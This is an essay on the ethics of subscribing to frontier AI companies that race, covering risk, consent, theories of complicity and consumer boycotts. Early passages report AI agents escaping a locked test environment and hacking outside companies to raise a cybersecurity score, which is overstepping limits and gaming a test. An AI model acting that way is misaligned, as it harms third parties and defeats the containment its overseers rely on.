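The company might be wrong to build advanced AI at all, to build it at racing speed, or to use a specific bad practice, such as testing a model behind weak safeguards. If building advanced AI is wrong at any speed, no frontier company deserves her money. If only the speed is wrong, she could pay a company that slowed down. If only the practice is wrong, she could pay a company that corrected it.

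People can accept one of these criticisms and reject the others. In July 2026, as Axios reported, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. According to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic made such announcements about a week apart. Someone could condemn the weak containment and still want both companies to keep developing AI as fast as they can. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, had nearly the opposite complaint. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but that a company under pressure to race has to cut corners.

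### A risk that most people have not accepted

The case against racing can be put in premises:

1. By racing, AI companies knowingly raise the chance of a catastrophe that could kill everyone.
2. Most of the people who would die have not agreed to take that chance and can't avoid it.
3. It is wrong to expose people to a grave risk without their agreement, unless this is necessary for a benefit large enough to justify it.
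4. A slower pace would bring nearly the same benefits with less risk.
5. So racing is wrong.

Some of the evidence for premise 1 comes from the companies' own staff. Coxon wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were "gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, quotes a reply from Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research. Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Hubinger agreed with Coxon about the danger and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one.

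A 10% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 800 million expected deaths. But Hubinger's figure covers everything that might go wrong with AI in ten years, not just the risk added by racing. If the chance would still be 8% with every developer going slowly, racing adds 2 percentage points, or 160 million expected deaths. Someone who objects to building AI at all would count all 800 million.

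These percentages are personal judgements that nobody can check against a record of past extinctions. Still, Coxon had little to gain by exaggerating. He left about two months before he would have received any Anthropic shares, though he kept a stake in OpenAI.

The employees' letter *Pacing the Frontier* is more cautious than Coxon. Its signatories, who include Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, numbered 1,324 by early August, according to Willison (2026). They asked the US government to support work on tools for slowing AI development, which Nolan reported were for use if slowing down ever became necessary. They did not call racing wrong. Leo Gao of OpenAI went further in a personal comment, describing a "deadly race" that nobody would quit alone. OpenAI endorsed the letter as a company, but its statement, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*,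 said it expected the need to slow down to arise "at some point in the future".

By September, Amodei thought that point had come. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "building it too fast is reckless" and that companies must improve their models more slowly. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors and that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had behaved like a fanatical collective, which could do catastrophic damage if it were more capable. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman warned on November 30 that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding.

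None of these people is admitting to a wrong by acknowledging the risk. A researcher who puts it at 10% can consistently stay in her job if she believes it would be 12% without her work. But people who have acknowledged the risk can't later use ignorance of it as an excuse.

Premise 3 needs its exception because people constantly put one another at risk without asking. Drivers endanger pedestrians, and most of us accept this because the risk is small, nearly everyone benefits from roads, and elected governments set the rules. The risk from AI may be far larger, and few rules govern it. VandeHei and Allen observed in early December that Amodei's first essay had led to no new laws in eleven weeks. People who use a chatbot haven't thereby agreed to a race, and those who never use one face the same danger.

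Joshua Achiam raised the issue of consent in a farewell message to colleagues at OpenAI, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI #179 Part 2*. He wanted all of humanity to have some say in the company's work eventually, but knew of no roadmap for arranging it. He also thought that progress always involves risk, which people should manage instead of turning away from progress.

### What a slower pace would cost

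Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If Amodei is right, delaying AI would also harm people who never agreed to the delay. One could reply that exposing people to a danger is worse than failing to rescue them sooner, but that may not persuade a patient who is dying before a cure arrives.

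The size of the benefits is a strong reason to build AI but a much weaker reason to race. Amodei thinks one or two extra years spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. On the illustrative figures used earlier, a two-year delay saves more lives in expectation than it loses if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than about 0.18 percentage points. Someone who puts that chance near 10% and thinks the delay would greatly reduce it should expect a much bigger reduction than that.

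A defender of racing therefore has to argue that the extra time would be useless or harmful. Amodei thought it would have been useless in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He compares using weak models for this research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The extra time could be harmful if less careful developers, in China or elsewhere, used it to catch up.

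### Whether a careful company makes the race safer

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei defends Anthropic by arguing that a company can join the race and improve it. He says a careful company can publish safety methods for others to copy and attract talented people who want to work responsibly. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them, and reports that those companies then take more interest in those practices. He calls this a "race to the top" and thinks it can make the whole industry safer than it would be without Anthropic.

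In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Sanders argue that the market has changed the two companies more than they have changed it. They say both companies began because their founders feared what unrestrained corporations would do with AI, but then gave in to the same incentives as those corporations. Schneier and Sanders still think the products do a lot of good, and would like public agencies to run them.

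Other critics say Anthropic's founders were speeding up the race before the company existed. Amodei helped lead the OpenAI team that built GPT-2 and GPT-3, and the journalist Karen Hao reports that he insisted on making GPT-3 as large as possible when some colleagues preferred to go gradually. He reasoned that a lead would give OpenAI time to make its strongest models safe before releasing them. But GPT-3 led researchers at Google and Meta to ask for large models, and their executives agreed after ChatGPT succeeded. Until then, according to Hao, no other company spent so freely on larger models, which casts doubt on the claim that someone else would have done the same at about the same time.

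Amodei admits part of this, writing that a race to the top works better if the careful company is in the lead, but that being ahead also accelerates the field. He says Anthropic has made many mistakes, but its record supports the strategy overall because it has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. It has let outside evaluators work inside the company, and it recently delayed the start of training for its next model by six weeks.

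These sacrifices are evidence that Anthropic will give something up for caution. They can't show that the world is safer with Anthropic in it, since nobody can observe the race that would have happened without it. If the company's existence brought dangerous systems forward by a year, it would take almost nine six-week delays to make up for that. Its safety research might be worth more than the lost year, but the best evidence for that would be a method that works on superintelligence, and Hubinger says that Anthropic doesn't have one. Even if Anthropic tries its best, it may still be wrong to build stronger AI, just as a surgeon may be wrong to attempt an operation that nobody knows how to perform on a patient who hasn't agreed to it.

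### Whether companies exaggerate the danger

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, would reject premise 1. Hallas (2026) reports in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* that Sacks suggested Coxon's resignation was "orchestrated". Sacks calls Amodei's plan for legislation "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the industry they are supposed to restrain. He argues that a big lab with one family of models can absorb the fixed costs of complying, but a business that makes many small custom models can't. Other sceptics think that companies talk about extinction to make their products seem all-powerful.

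Even people who think the danger is real complain about exaggeration. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) criticises what he calls "doomerism", a quasi-religious way of thinking about AI risk, and says that some of its most vocal proponents called for extreme measures without the evidence to justify them.

Sacks may be right that Amodei's rules would favour large companies, but they could still be necessary. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thinks Trump is foolish to say that AI needs no regulation, but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the rules. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make the risks worse, and so wouldn't trust the industry to regulate itself.

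To refute premise 1, a sceptic has to show that the risk from racing is negligible, not just that catastrophe is unlikely. As with the revolver, an act can be wrong even if it will probably harm nobody. If Hubinger's estimate is ten times too high, the expected loss is still 80 million lives. The sceptic could argue that racing adds almost nothing to that loss, or that the estimate is thousands of times too high. Either might be true, but suspicion of the companies' motives is weak evidence for either.

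### Pressure from rivals

Lawyers and philosophers distinguish between justification and excuse. A justified act was right in the circumstances, while an excused act was wrong but the person who did it deserves little or no blame.

AI companies can cite their rivals in both ways. Anthropic, Amodei's company, has said that a pause by one lab would "change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider deliberation that is missing. This attempted justification depends on how far a rival would make up for the work the company gave up.

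A company might offer the race as an excuse, arguing that nobody could reasonably expect it to stop alone. A cashier who hands over a bank's money at gunpoint has a strong excuse of this kind. An AI company that slows down risks serious losses of customers, staff and investors, but we generally expect businesses to accept losses rather than endanger people's lives. And unlike the cashier, who didn't choose to face a gunman, the founders of these companies chose to enter a competition they thought was dangerous.

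The companies also have some freedom despite the pressure from rivals. Anthropic managed a six-week delay, and OpenAI paused its model training after the attack on Hugging Face. A company that can delay or pause its work can probably also contain its tests better, so pressure from rivals is a poorer excuse for weak safeguards than for not stopping altogether. The companies may also overestimate the pressure. At Anthropic, Coxon sometimes sensed "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped people there justify pushing ahead.

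An OpenAI employee who posts as roon wrote in July that he would probably press a "magic button" that slowed AI development worldwide. The policy analyst Adam Thierer replied that anyone at a leading lab who wants a global pause should leave the field at once or be a hypocrite. Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety, said that by this logic anyone who dreams of world peace must disarm unilaterally. Eth is right that roon's position is consistent, but his comparison overstates what companies risk by slowing down. Disarming may expose a country's citizens to attack, whereas a company mainly risks losses for its shareholders, unless a more dangerous rival takes its place.

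Mowshowitz compares the AI race to a stag hunt, a game in which hunters catch a stag if they all work together, but anyone who hunts it while the others go after hares gets nothing. Unlike the players in a prisoner's dilemma, each hunter would cooperate if he could count on the rest. If the race is a stag hunt, a company has a fair excuse for not slowing down much by itself, but none for refusing a reliable agreement. The leading companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September, and several of their leaders have since asked for binding limits. This counts in their favour as long as they don't lobby against those limits when a legislature proposes them.

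It matters to the subscriber whether pressure from rivals justifies racing or only excuses it. If it justifies racing, there is no wrong for her to be complicit in. If it only excuses the company, racing is still wrong, and the excuse doesn't apply to her. Similarly, when a gunman forces a cashier to hand over money, the threat to the cashier doesn't excuse a bystander who willingly helps carry the money to the gunman's car.

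### A customer who is unsure

The subscriber may still not know whether the company is acting wrongly. One way to handle this doubt is to treat it as a risk. She estimates how much she would give up each month to avoid paying a company she was certain was acting wrongly, then multiplies that amount by the probability that this company is.

Suppose she would give up $40 a month. She thinks there is a 10% chance that building advanced AI is wrong at any speed, and a further 20% chance that building it is permissible but racing is wrong. For a company with weak safeguards, she adds a 30% chance that its safeguards are wrong even though the race isn't. These possibilities exclude one another, so she can add them up:

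| Company | Chance that it acts wrongly | Weight against paying it each month |
|---|---|---|
| Builds slowly, with good safeguards | 10% | $4 |
| Races, with good safeguards | 30% | $12 |
| Races, with weak safeguards | 60% | $24 |

If each company's chatbot is worth $15 a month to her beyond its price, she should avoid only the company that races with weak safeguards. At that value, she should cancel whenever the chance of wrongdoing is above 37.5%. So she can have a reason to cancel without being convinced that racing is wrong, though a slight suspicion may not be enough.

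The $40 must not include the expected harm of her payment, which she has estimated separately. If she cares only about what her money causes, the figure should be zero.

Some philosophers reject the method because they think doubt about morality differs from doubt about facts. In their view, what the subscriber ought to do depends on whether racing is wrong, not on how likely she thinks it is. They may be right, but that doesn't help her while she is unsure. A more practical worry is that a small chance of an extreme view can outweigh everything else in the calculation. If she gives a 1% chance to a view on which it is worth $10,000 a month to avoid paying, that view alone counts for $100 a month against paying, more than six times what the chatbot is worth to her. She has the same reason to distrust that result as to distrust the mugger who promises a fantastic reward.

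Even if the company is certainly acting wrongly, she still has to decide whether $40 is a sensible figure. That depends on how closely a monthly payment connects her to what the company does.

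## When a customer is complicit

A man who draws a bank's floor plan for someone he knows to be a robber is complicit in the robbery, but the baker who sold the robber breakfast isn't. If an AI company does wrong by racing, a customer who pays it $20 a month is somewhere in between. Philosophers disagree about where, because they disagree about what makes anyone complicit. In *Consumer Complicity and Labor Exploitation*, Brock asks separately whether buyers are complicit, whether they are culpable and what they should do about it. The questions are worth separating because someone can be complicit without deserving much blame.

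### Sharing a plan

In February 1945, about 8,000 Allied airmen bombed Dresden and started a firestorm that killed tens of thousands of people. The fire would have been just as deadly with one fewer airman. In *Complicitous Accountability*, Kutz (2000) nevertheless holds each airman accountable for the firestorm because each intentionally took part in it. On this view, people who intentionally take part in a wrong are accountable for it whatever difference they make.

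As Katz explains in *Consumer Complicity and the Problem of Individual Causal Efficacy*, Kutz thinks people act together when their ideas of a shared goal overlap and each does something meant to contribute to it. They don't have to want the goal. An airman who hated a raid but flew on it to avoid a dishonourable discharge still counts as taking part.

A person can be accountable without deserving punishment. *Christopher Kutz on Complicity* suggests that the airmen ought to have regretted what happened, remembered it and examined their part in it, which nobody would expect of someone who had stayed home in Iowa. There would be something wrong with an airman who said he didn't care what happened because he hadn't affected the number of deaths.

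The subscriber gives her friend a similar answer, but it is much less clear that she has joined in anything. She pays for help with her work, not to help the company beat its rivals. The philosopher David Schwartz argues that the collective that produces a garment includes the shoppers who buy it, because their purchases are the whole point of making and selling clothes. Katz replies that a shopper wants a dress, not a profit for the shop.

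Another philosopher, Adrienne Martin, thinks a shopper joins the other customers instead. Together they signal demand, which does affect what companies produce, and each shares responsibility for what the group does. But people who buy the same product for their own reasons don't seem to be acting together. Lawford-Smith, in *Does Purchasing Make Consumers Complicit in Global Labour Injustice?*, observes that the world's consumers have no way to make decisions together, so if one of them said "we should stop exploiting the poor", another could fairly ask who "we" refers to.

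A man who subscribes because he wants his favourite company to reach superintelligence first is an exception, because he shares its plan. Lawford-Smith also makes an exception for the few clients of a fashion house who are rich enough to influence what it produces. A business that spends millions of dollars a year on AI and presses its supplier to release the next model sooner might be in a similar position.

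Kutz's account therefore distinguishes the enthusiast from the reluctant subscriber, though each pays the company the same $20. That seems right as a judgement of their attitudes, but less satisfactory as a full account of their complicity, because the reluctant subscriber knows what the company does with her money and pays anyway.

### Contributing to someone else's wrong

In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Lepora and Goodin define complicity by contribution instead of a shared plan. A complicit person makes a secondary contribution, causal or potentially causal, to a wrong that someone else commits. People who carry out a wrong together are co-principals, which is worse than being complicit. Someone who merely pardons a wrong that is wholly in the past may contribute nothing to it, and so may not be complicit.

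Katz tests this definition on two shoppers. Aisha finds a dress on Bob's market cart, and Bob tells her that child slaves made it in his factory. If she buys it, he will have noticeably more money to keep the factory running. Carla finds a similar dress in Big Box, a national chain that buys from factories that use child slaves. Suppose Big Box would stop stocking the dresses only if fewer than 10,000 people a year bought them, and a million people do. Carla's purchase then makes no difference, yet most people would think that she is complicit too. It would be very odd if Aisha could avoid complicity by buying her dresses from a bigger shop.

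Katz argues that Carla does contribute. If 10,000 strangers each throw a rock at a man when ten rocks would have been enough to kill him, it is hard to believe that none of them contributed to his death. Carla's purchase is likewise one of the purchases that together kept the dresses in the shop. Lepora and Goodin would also count her purchase as potentially essential, because it would have mattered if nearly everyone else had stayed away. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a summary of their book, illustrates this with a backup assassin who would have been needed only if the first had missed.

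The same summary gives their formula for how much blame a complicit person deserves:

blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

Badness is how bad the principal wrongdoer's act is. Responsibility depends on whether the person acted voluntarily, knew she was contributing to the wrongdoer's act, and knew that act was wrong. A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint is complicit in the robbery, but his responsibility is zero, so he deserves no blame.

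Shared purpose is added separately, so it counts even when the contribution is tiny. The enthusiast who pays $20 to help his company win is more to blame than the reluctant subscriber, even if he contributes no more than she does. She doesn't share that purpose, so only the first product in the sum applies to her. Her responsibility is high because she pays voluntarily and believes the race is dangerous, so how much she is to blame depends almost entirely on the size of her contribution.

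Lepora and Goodin grade contributions on six features and suggest combining the grades into a weighted average from 0 to 100. Lawford-Smith applies the features to ordinary purchases. Buyers almost never help to plan an injustice, and their purchases are almost never central to it. But the purchases are sometimes close to the injustice in the causal chain, usually can't be undone, and are often part of a long series. Companies also respond to what customers buy, though not the other way round. Lawford-Smith concludes that consumers probably get a high score for contribution, but Katz uses the same framework and finds the contribution tiny.

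They differ partly because an average can be high even when one feature scores zero. Suppose the subscriber scores 0 for centrality and 0 for planning, 50 for closeness and 50 for responsiveness, and 100 each for making payments she can't undo and for making them every month. With equal weights, her average is 50. If a business that paid 9,000 times as much scored 1 for centrality and the same for everything else, its average would be only 50.2. The average therefore can't be a sensible measure of how much each contributes. If centrality instead multiplies the other features, the subscriber's contribution is close to nothing, as Katz thinks.

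### Filling a role

Several philosophers have used the example of meat to explain complicity. McPherson argues in *Why I am a Vegan* that the institutions behind most animal products act wrongly on a massive scale, and that using their products is wrongful complicity.

The Prindle Institute (2022) retells McPherson's test case. Alice wants a house near a good school. The estate agent with the best selection is a racist who keeps the area homogeneous by showing its houses only to people of Alice's race. If other agents have reasonable alternatives, it seems wrong for Alice to use this one. McPherson's explanation is that she would be cooperating with the agent's wrongful plan. As Katz reports, McPherson thinks it plausible that knowingly filling a role in such a plan is wrong even if this doesn't help the plan succeed.

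An AI company's plan also has a role for customers, since it sells its current models to pay for developing the next ones. But Alice is closer to the wrong than the subscriber is. The agent discriminates by showing her a house that he would hide from a black family, whereas the company doesn't race by having a chatbot rewrite the subscriber's email. It also matters, under the proviso about alternatives, whether the subscriber has a reasonable one. She does if a company that isn't racing sells a chatbot nearly as good, or if she can manage without one.

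Katz doubts a role alone is enough. If Carla's purchase could never have any effect on Big Box, it is hard to see what would make it part of the shop's plan. The philosopher Julia Driver similarly requires that a participant's act be of a kind that can contribute to such outcomes, even if it doesn't this time. If purchases were not of that kind, a shopper could say she was only consuming waste, like someone who takes a discarded dress from the skip behind the shop.

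Driver also worries about complicity's effect on character, because someone who gets used to making small contributions to other people's wrongs may become indifferent to wrongdoing and later make a large one. Driver also suggests that virtue involves having the right attitude toward good and evil, which a knowingly complicit person may lack. Nobody has tested the prediction about habits on AI customers, and a subscriber who thinks carefully about her $20 every month may well become less indifferent.

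### Whether the money supports the wrong

Customers tend to think about where their money goes. Watts Martin's *AI's chicken sandwich problem* (2026) compares AI companies to the restaurant chain Chick-fil-A. A chicken sandwich isn't anti-queer, but Martin won't buy one there because of what the company will do with the money. Martin's complaints about AI companies mostly concern politics and copyright, but someone who objects to racing can reason the same way.

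Budolfson, in *The Inefficacy Objection to Deontology*, argues that this reasoning fails for most purchases:

1. When a supply chain is long and complex, one purchase can't be expected to change how much the producer makes.
2. For similar reasons, it can't be expected to change the producer's profits.
3. So the buyer doesn't benefit the producer, and can't be complicit by supporting it.

Budolfson accepts that a supermarket may take slightly more money when someone buys a chicken. But it is the farm that mistreats the chickens, and its profits stay the same.

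This is much less convincing for an AI subscription, because the customer directly pays the company that is racing and adds to its revenue. If she uses the chatbot so heavily that the company loses money on her, Budolfson's argument might seem to clear her of complicity, but she still helps the company attract investors.

A defender of the subscriber could say that she supports the company without supporting its racing. Katz discusses an agency that funds the arts through a government that is carrying out ethnic cleansing elsewhere in the country. Katz thinks the agency is complicit, perhaps because its money lends legitimacy to everything the government does. The defense is even weaker for the AI subscriber, because she doesn't earmark her money and much of it goes into research.

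Even so, Budolfson wouldn't conclude that a direct payment is seriously wrong. Drivers buy petrol directly, or nearly so, from oil companies, with less slack in the supply chain than there is for meat. Budolfson thinks that buying it is often permissible, even though those companies routinely commit serious wrongs.

### How essential the harm is

Budolfson proposes that a purchase is more objectionable the more essential the harm behind it is. How essential the harm is depends on how different the world would have to be for the same act to succeed without it. A tin of vegetables may have a lot of harm behind it, from fertiliser and fuel. But better regulation could remove most of that harm without changing the vegetables, so there is no strong reason not to buy the tin.

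In one of Budolfson's examples, a company makes a skin cream by painfully killing innocent people and extracting a substance from their bodies. One victim is enough for about 100,000 bottles. A second company makes a similar cream in the normal way, but its suppliers and the oil companies that fuel its lorries do just as much harm per bottle. Even if buying a bottle of either makes no difference to anyone's suffering, most people think that a patient who needs one of the creams should choose the second. Budolfson draws the same contrast between a watch that the Nazi regime produced in an ordinary factory and soap that it made from the bodies of its victims.

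By this standard, a chatbot subscription looks more like the vegetables or the watch. If every company stopped training stronger models, the subscriber's chatbot would answer her questions just as well.

But Budolfson also considers how a product came about. If mistreating people is essential to a company's business plan, that ties the mistreatment more closely to its goods. A customer who insists on the newest model may be asking for something that only a racing company could have produced so soon. Oddly, the objection would fade as the model got older, since a model that required racing in 2026 might be one that a careful company could have built by 2028. Budolfson says something similar about medical knowledge from Nazi experiments. There were strong reasons not to use it in 1942, when researchers had no other way to get it, but not today, when they could easily get it by acceptable means.

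Another reason the proposal fits a race less well is that Budolfson's examples concern harm already done in making a product, while the subscriber fears a future catastrophe. Suppose a man sells excellent cakes to raise money for a bomb. Making the cakes doesn't require a bomb, but anyone who knows what he is saving for should buy cakes elsewhere. Budolfson could answer that the proposal is meant for acts that make no difference, whereas buying a cake might help the man build the bomb. Yet even if he had already raised enough money, many people would be unwilling to buy from him, and how the cakes are made doesn't explain why.

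### Customers, investors and employees

The theories differ less about which people are more complicit than others. Under most of them, a person's degree of complicity depends on whether she shares the company's aim, what she gives the company and how freely she acts.

| Involvement | Shares the company's aim | What the company gains | Freedom to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paying for a subscription | Rarely | $240 a year | High |
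| Using a free version | Rarely | Data and a higher user count | High |
| Using a product at an employer's insistence | Rarely | Little beyond what the employer pays | Limited |
| Buying the company's shares | Often | Capital, if the shares are new | High |
| Holding shares through a pension fund | Rarely | Very little | Limited |
| Doing research for the company | Usually | Skilled work | High, at the cost of a job |

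An AI company offers free access in the hope of gaining something, whereas the shop gains nothing from the person who takes a dress from the skip, so that person is a poor comparison for a free user. Someone who runs an already published model on her own computer can more plausibly say she is consuming what is left over.

An employee who must use a chatbot at work is a little like the bank teller, though losing a job is a weaker threat than a gun. In the summary of Lepora and Goodin's view, an engineer who helps build an oppressive system to avoid being dismissed is complicit. Using a chatbot to write reports contributes far less than building one. The manager who chose the product bears more of the responsibility than the employee, because the manager knows as much about the company and has more freedom to choose another product.

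Investors are more closely connected to the company's aim than customers are, because they profit if it wins. Katz cites the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah on why some people want their institutions to sell shares in companies that do wrong, even if selling would have little influence. Appiah suggests that owning the shares can feel like a moral stain because it conflicts with what the owners stand for. Someone who chose the shares has more reason to feel this than someone whose pension fund chose them for her.

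Researchers at the company fit Kutz's account best because they share the company's goal, at least in outline, and each does something to advance it. They needn't be enthusiastic, just as the reluctant airman wasn't. *Complicity and Conditions of Agency* offers an alternative account, in which people can be complicit because their professional role depends on the principles of the organisation they work for. This could explain why a scientist whose job is to make the next model stronger seems more complicit than a cook in the staff canteen, though both want the company to do well.

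A safety researcher's complicity is harder to judge. She may have joined only to make the company's models less dangerous, but if the company can't release a model until she has tested it, her work also helps it race. Lepora and Goodin would say she contributes a lot while sharing little of the company's purpose. The subscriber contributes much less than she does, but may do nothing to make the race safer.

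### If nearly everyone is complicit

Budolfson objects that simple appeals to complicity would forbid almost every purchase, because they treat a product's connection to wrongdoing as a strong reason not to buy it. Oil companies do serious wrong, transport firms benefit from their abuses through cheaper fuel, and lorries carry nearly every product. Nearly all products could soon have a similar connection to AI, as more firms use it.

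Taxes are the easiest case. If a government spends some of them on helping its AI companies win a race, taxpayers contribute to the race and fill a role in the government's plan. But the law requires them to pay, so their responsibility is low on Lepora and Goodin's formula. Taxpayers also differ from McPherson's estate agent because they have no reasonable alternative. And paying tax doesn't usually amount to sharing the government's plan in Kutz's sense.

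People who choose to search with Google help fund its part in the race, because Google sells advertisements next to its search results and also builds frontier AI models. If the subscriber is complicit because she contributes money or fills a customer's role, so are they. A defender of these theories should probably accept this and say that the contribution is smaller. Google may earn far less from a few searches than from a monthly subscription, but it could earn more from a person who searches all day than from one who subscribes for a single month.

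Buying bread from a bakery that uses a chatbot is further removed from the race than subscribing to the chatbot. Suppose the baker spends 0.1% of her revenue on AI. On average, half a cent from a $5 loaf then reaches an AI company, which is 1/4,000 of the subscriber's $20. If the baker pays a fixed monthly fee, the company gets nothing from an extra loaf. Lepora and Goodin also hold that a contribution shrinks as more people's choices come between it and the wrong, and here the baker's choice to keep her subscription comes in between.

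McPherson's account needs a limit like this. If the baker does wrong by filling a role in the AI company's plan, then her customers do wrong by filling a role in hers, and their employers by filling a role in theirs. Unless complicity weakens with distance, it would spread through the whole economy. Watts Martin draws a similar line in practice, and has no qualms about occasionally asking Apple's Siri AI a question even though Google's models are part of it.

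Kutz's account mostly avoids the problem with customers, but Lawford-Smith argues that it overreaches in another way. In Lawford-Smith's example, Manu hears that his workmates want to play rugby in a park, so he drives some picnickers off the pitch by shouting, kicking their plates and spitting in their salad. He intends this as a contribution to the game. Lawford-Smith reads Kutz as making everyone in a shared project accountable for what each does to advance it, so the workmates would be accountable for how Manu treated the picnickers. Every researcher at an AI company would likewise be accountable if a colleague secretly lied to a regulator to speed up a release. One could drop that part of the principle and still hold the airmen accountable for the raid.

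Budolfson's proposal handles the three examples best, since taxes, searches and bread don't require a dangerous race. But it also implies that there is little wrong with the subscription itself. Someone who feels sure that paying a racing company is worse than buying bread will also need to consider the customer's contribution to the race.

### What complicity adds to the effects

Katz varies the price of Carla's dress to see how much a tiny contribution matters. If a shop that treats its workers well sells the same dress for the same price, she has no excuse for buying from Big Box. If the fair dress costs three times as much and she has little money to spend on her family, buying the slave-made one may not be wrong overall. If the fair dress costs three times as much but she would only have to give up some small pleasures to afford it, Katz is inclined to think she should buy it, but isn't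 sure that such a small contribution is enough to require it.

A very small risk of killing someone can be acceptable, as when we turn on a gas oven to cook dinner, but the race could be so bad that even a tiny fraction of it is serious. Suppose that racing adds 160 million expected deaths, as in the earlier illustration, and that companies will spend a total of $1 trillion on it. A year's subscription is 0.24 billionths of that sum. The same fraction of the expected deaths is about 0.04 of a death, and few people would accept a 4% chance of killing someone in return for a year's use of a chatbot.

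This multiplication relies on dividing a total harm by the amount of money that funded it, which gives the average effect, so it adds no new reason to cancel. If the subscriber has already counted the expected harm of her payment, she can't count the same deaths again as complicity. If she has good evidence that investors would replace every dollar she withheld, it is hard to see why she should answer for 0.04 of a death that would happen anyway.

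Complicity can add a consideration about a subscriber's attitude to the wrong and its victims. Katz thinks that integrity gives people a reason not to contribute to what they sincerely condemn. But an appeal to integrity alone gives a worried subscriber a stronger reason to cancel than it gives a neighbour who has never cared about the danger. It would be strange if she could improve her position by caring less.

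Respect for the victims doesn't have this problem. In another of Katz's examples, Bahani works at the only knife shop in town and sells a knife to a customer who is plainly about to attack people. Even if the attack never happens, Bahani has shown too little concern for those it might have hurt. Carla shows a little of the same disregard when she buys the dress. Katz compares this to giving offence and doesn't think it amounts to a clear wrong. If Carla also campaigns against sweatshops, she shows a great deal of concern overall, and refusing to buy the dress would show only slightly more. The AI subscriber could likewise show concern by campaigning for a slower race, though her friend might still question the $20 she pays.

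This makes the $40 a month from the earlier example look high for a reluctant subscriber, because she doesn't share the company's purpose and can't include the expected harm. For the enthusiast, who wants the company to win a race he knows is dangerous, $40 could easily be too low.

Arguments from complicity also give no weight to important outcomes, such as slowing the race. *Ethical Veganism and Free Riding* objects that they fail to account for the moral importance of reducing animals' suffering. A customer who cares only about avoiding complicity has done all she needs to do once she cancels, even if the race continues as before. Another customer who keeps her subscription and persuades a large firm to change suppliers would remain complicit, but might do far more to slow the race.

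A subscriber can learn from a theory of blame that she would deserve very little blame for renewing, and still not know whether to renew. A review of Gregory Mellema's book *Complicity and Moral Accountability* points out that people deciding whether to help a wrongdoer want to know if helping would be justified, not just whether they would have an excuse afterwards.

Lepora and Goodin consider whether complicity can be justified, drawing on experience of emergency medical work in war zones. An aid agency may have to give supplies to a warlord to reach people who would otherwise starve. Lepora and Goodin think the agency is complicit and does something wrong in itself, but may still be right to go ahead. A customer could say the same about paying a careful AI company to keep a reckless one from winning. But she would have to estimate whether her money makes the race any safer, while the agency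 can see the people it feeds.

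## Organised boycotts of AI companies

When a customer cancels quietly, nobody at the AI company can tell whether she feared the race or stopped needing a chatbot. If she joins a public boycott instead, her cancellation may persuade other people to leave, and the company learns what would bring them back. A company that would ignore one protester might also change course if it lost 100,000 customers, and a campaign can make a loss of that size achievable.

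### Counting the people one brings in

Suppose each person who cancels persuades k others on average, and each of them persuades k more. One person's decision then leads to

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1 / (1 − k)

cancellations, as long as k is below 1. The total is 2 if k is 0.5 and 10 if k is 0.9. If k is 1 or more, the boycott keeps growing until it runs out of people to persuade. By the earlier estimate, a year's subscription pays for about 0.07 seconds of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined work, so a subscriber with a k of 0.5 would take away 0.14 seconds.

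This multiplier is real only if the people she persuades would otherwise have kept paying. If a friend would have heard about the boycott a week later and cancelled then, she has cost the company only a week of his subscription. Several people may also claim credit for the same recruit. Suppose a man cancels after three friends urge him to. If any one of them could have persuaded him alone, none of the three made a difference. If it took all three, each made a difference, but their combined effect is still one cancellation.

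A campaign can also ask people to promise to cancel if 100,000 others make the same promise. That partly answers Kahn's worry that people who hold back can't count on others to join them.

A boycott's demand may matter more than the revenue it withholds. Suppose a company would delay its next model by six weeks if enough customers left in protest, and the number needed is equally likely to be anything from one to a million. Until the company agrees to the delay, each further cancellation has about a 1 in a million chance of triggering it. Six weeks is 3.6 million seconds, so the expected delay per cancellation is 3.6 seconds, about 50 times what the subscriber's money pays for. Even if there is only a 5% chance that the company would give in at all, the expected delay is 0.18 seconds. But this applies only if the boycotters ask for a delay, and those in the best-known boycott of an AI company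 asked for other things.

### QuitGPT's demands and numbers

The QuitGPT boycott began in early 2026, after records showed that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had given $25 million to MAGA Inc., a political fund that supports Donald Trump. On its website, QuitGPT also objected that the US immigration agency ICE screened résumés with a tool that ran on GPT-4. Its other complaints included users' delusions and the environmental effects of data centres.

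Support for the boycott surged at the end of February, when Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without human oversight. Farrant reports in *'Cancel ChatGPT'* that OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours.

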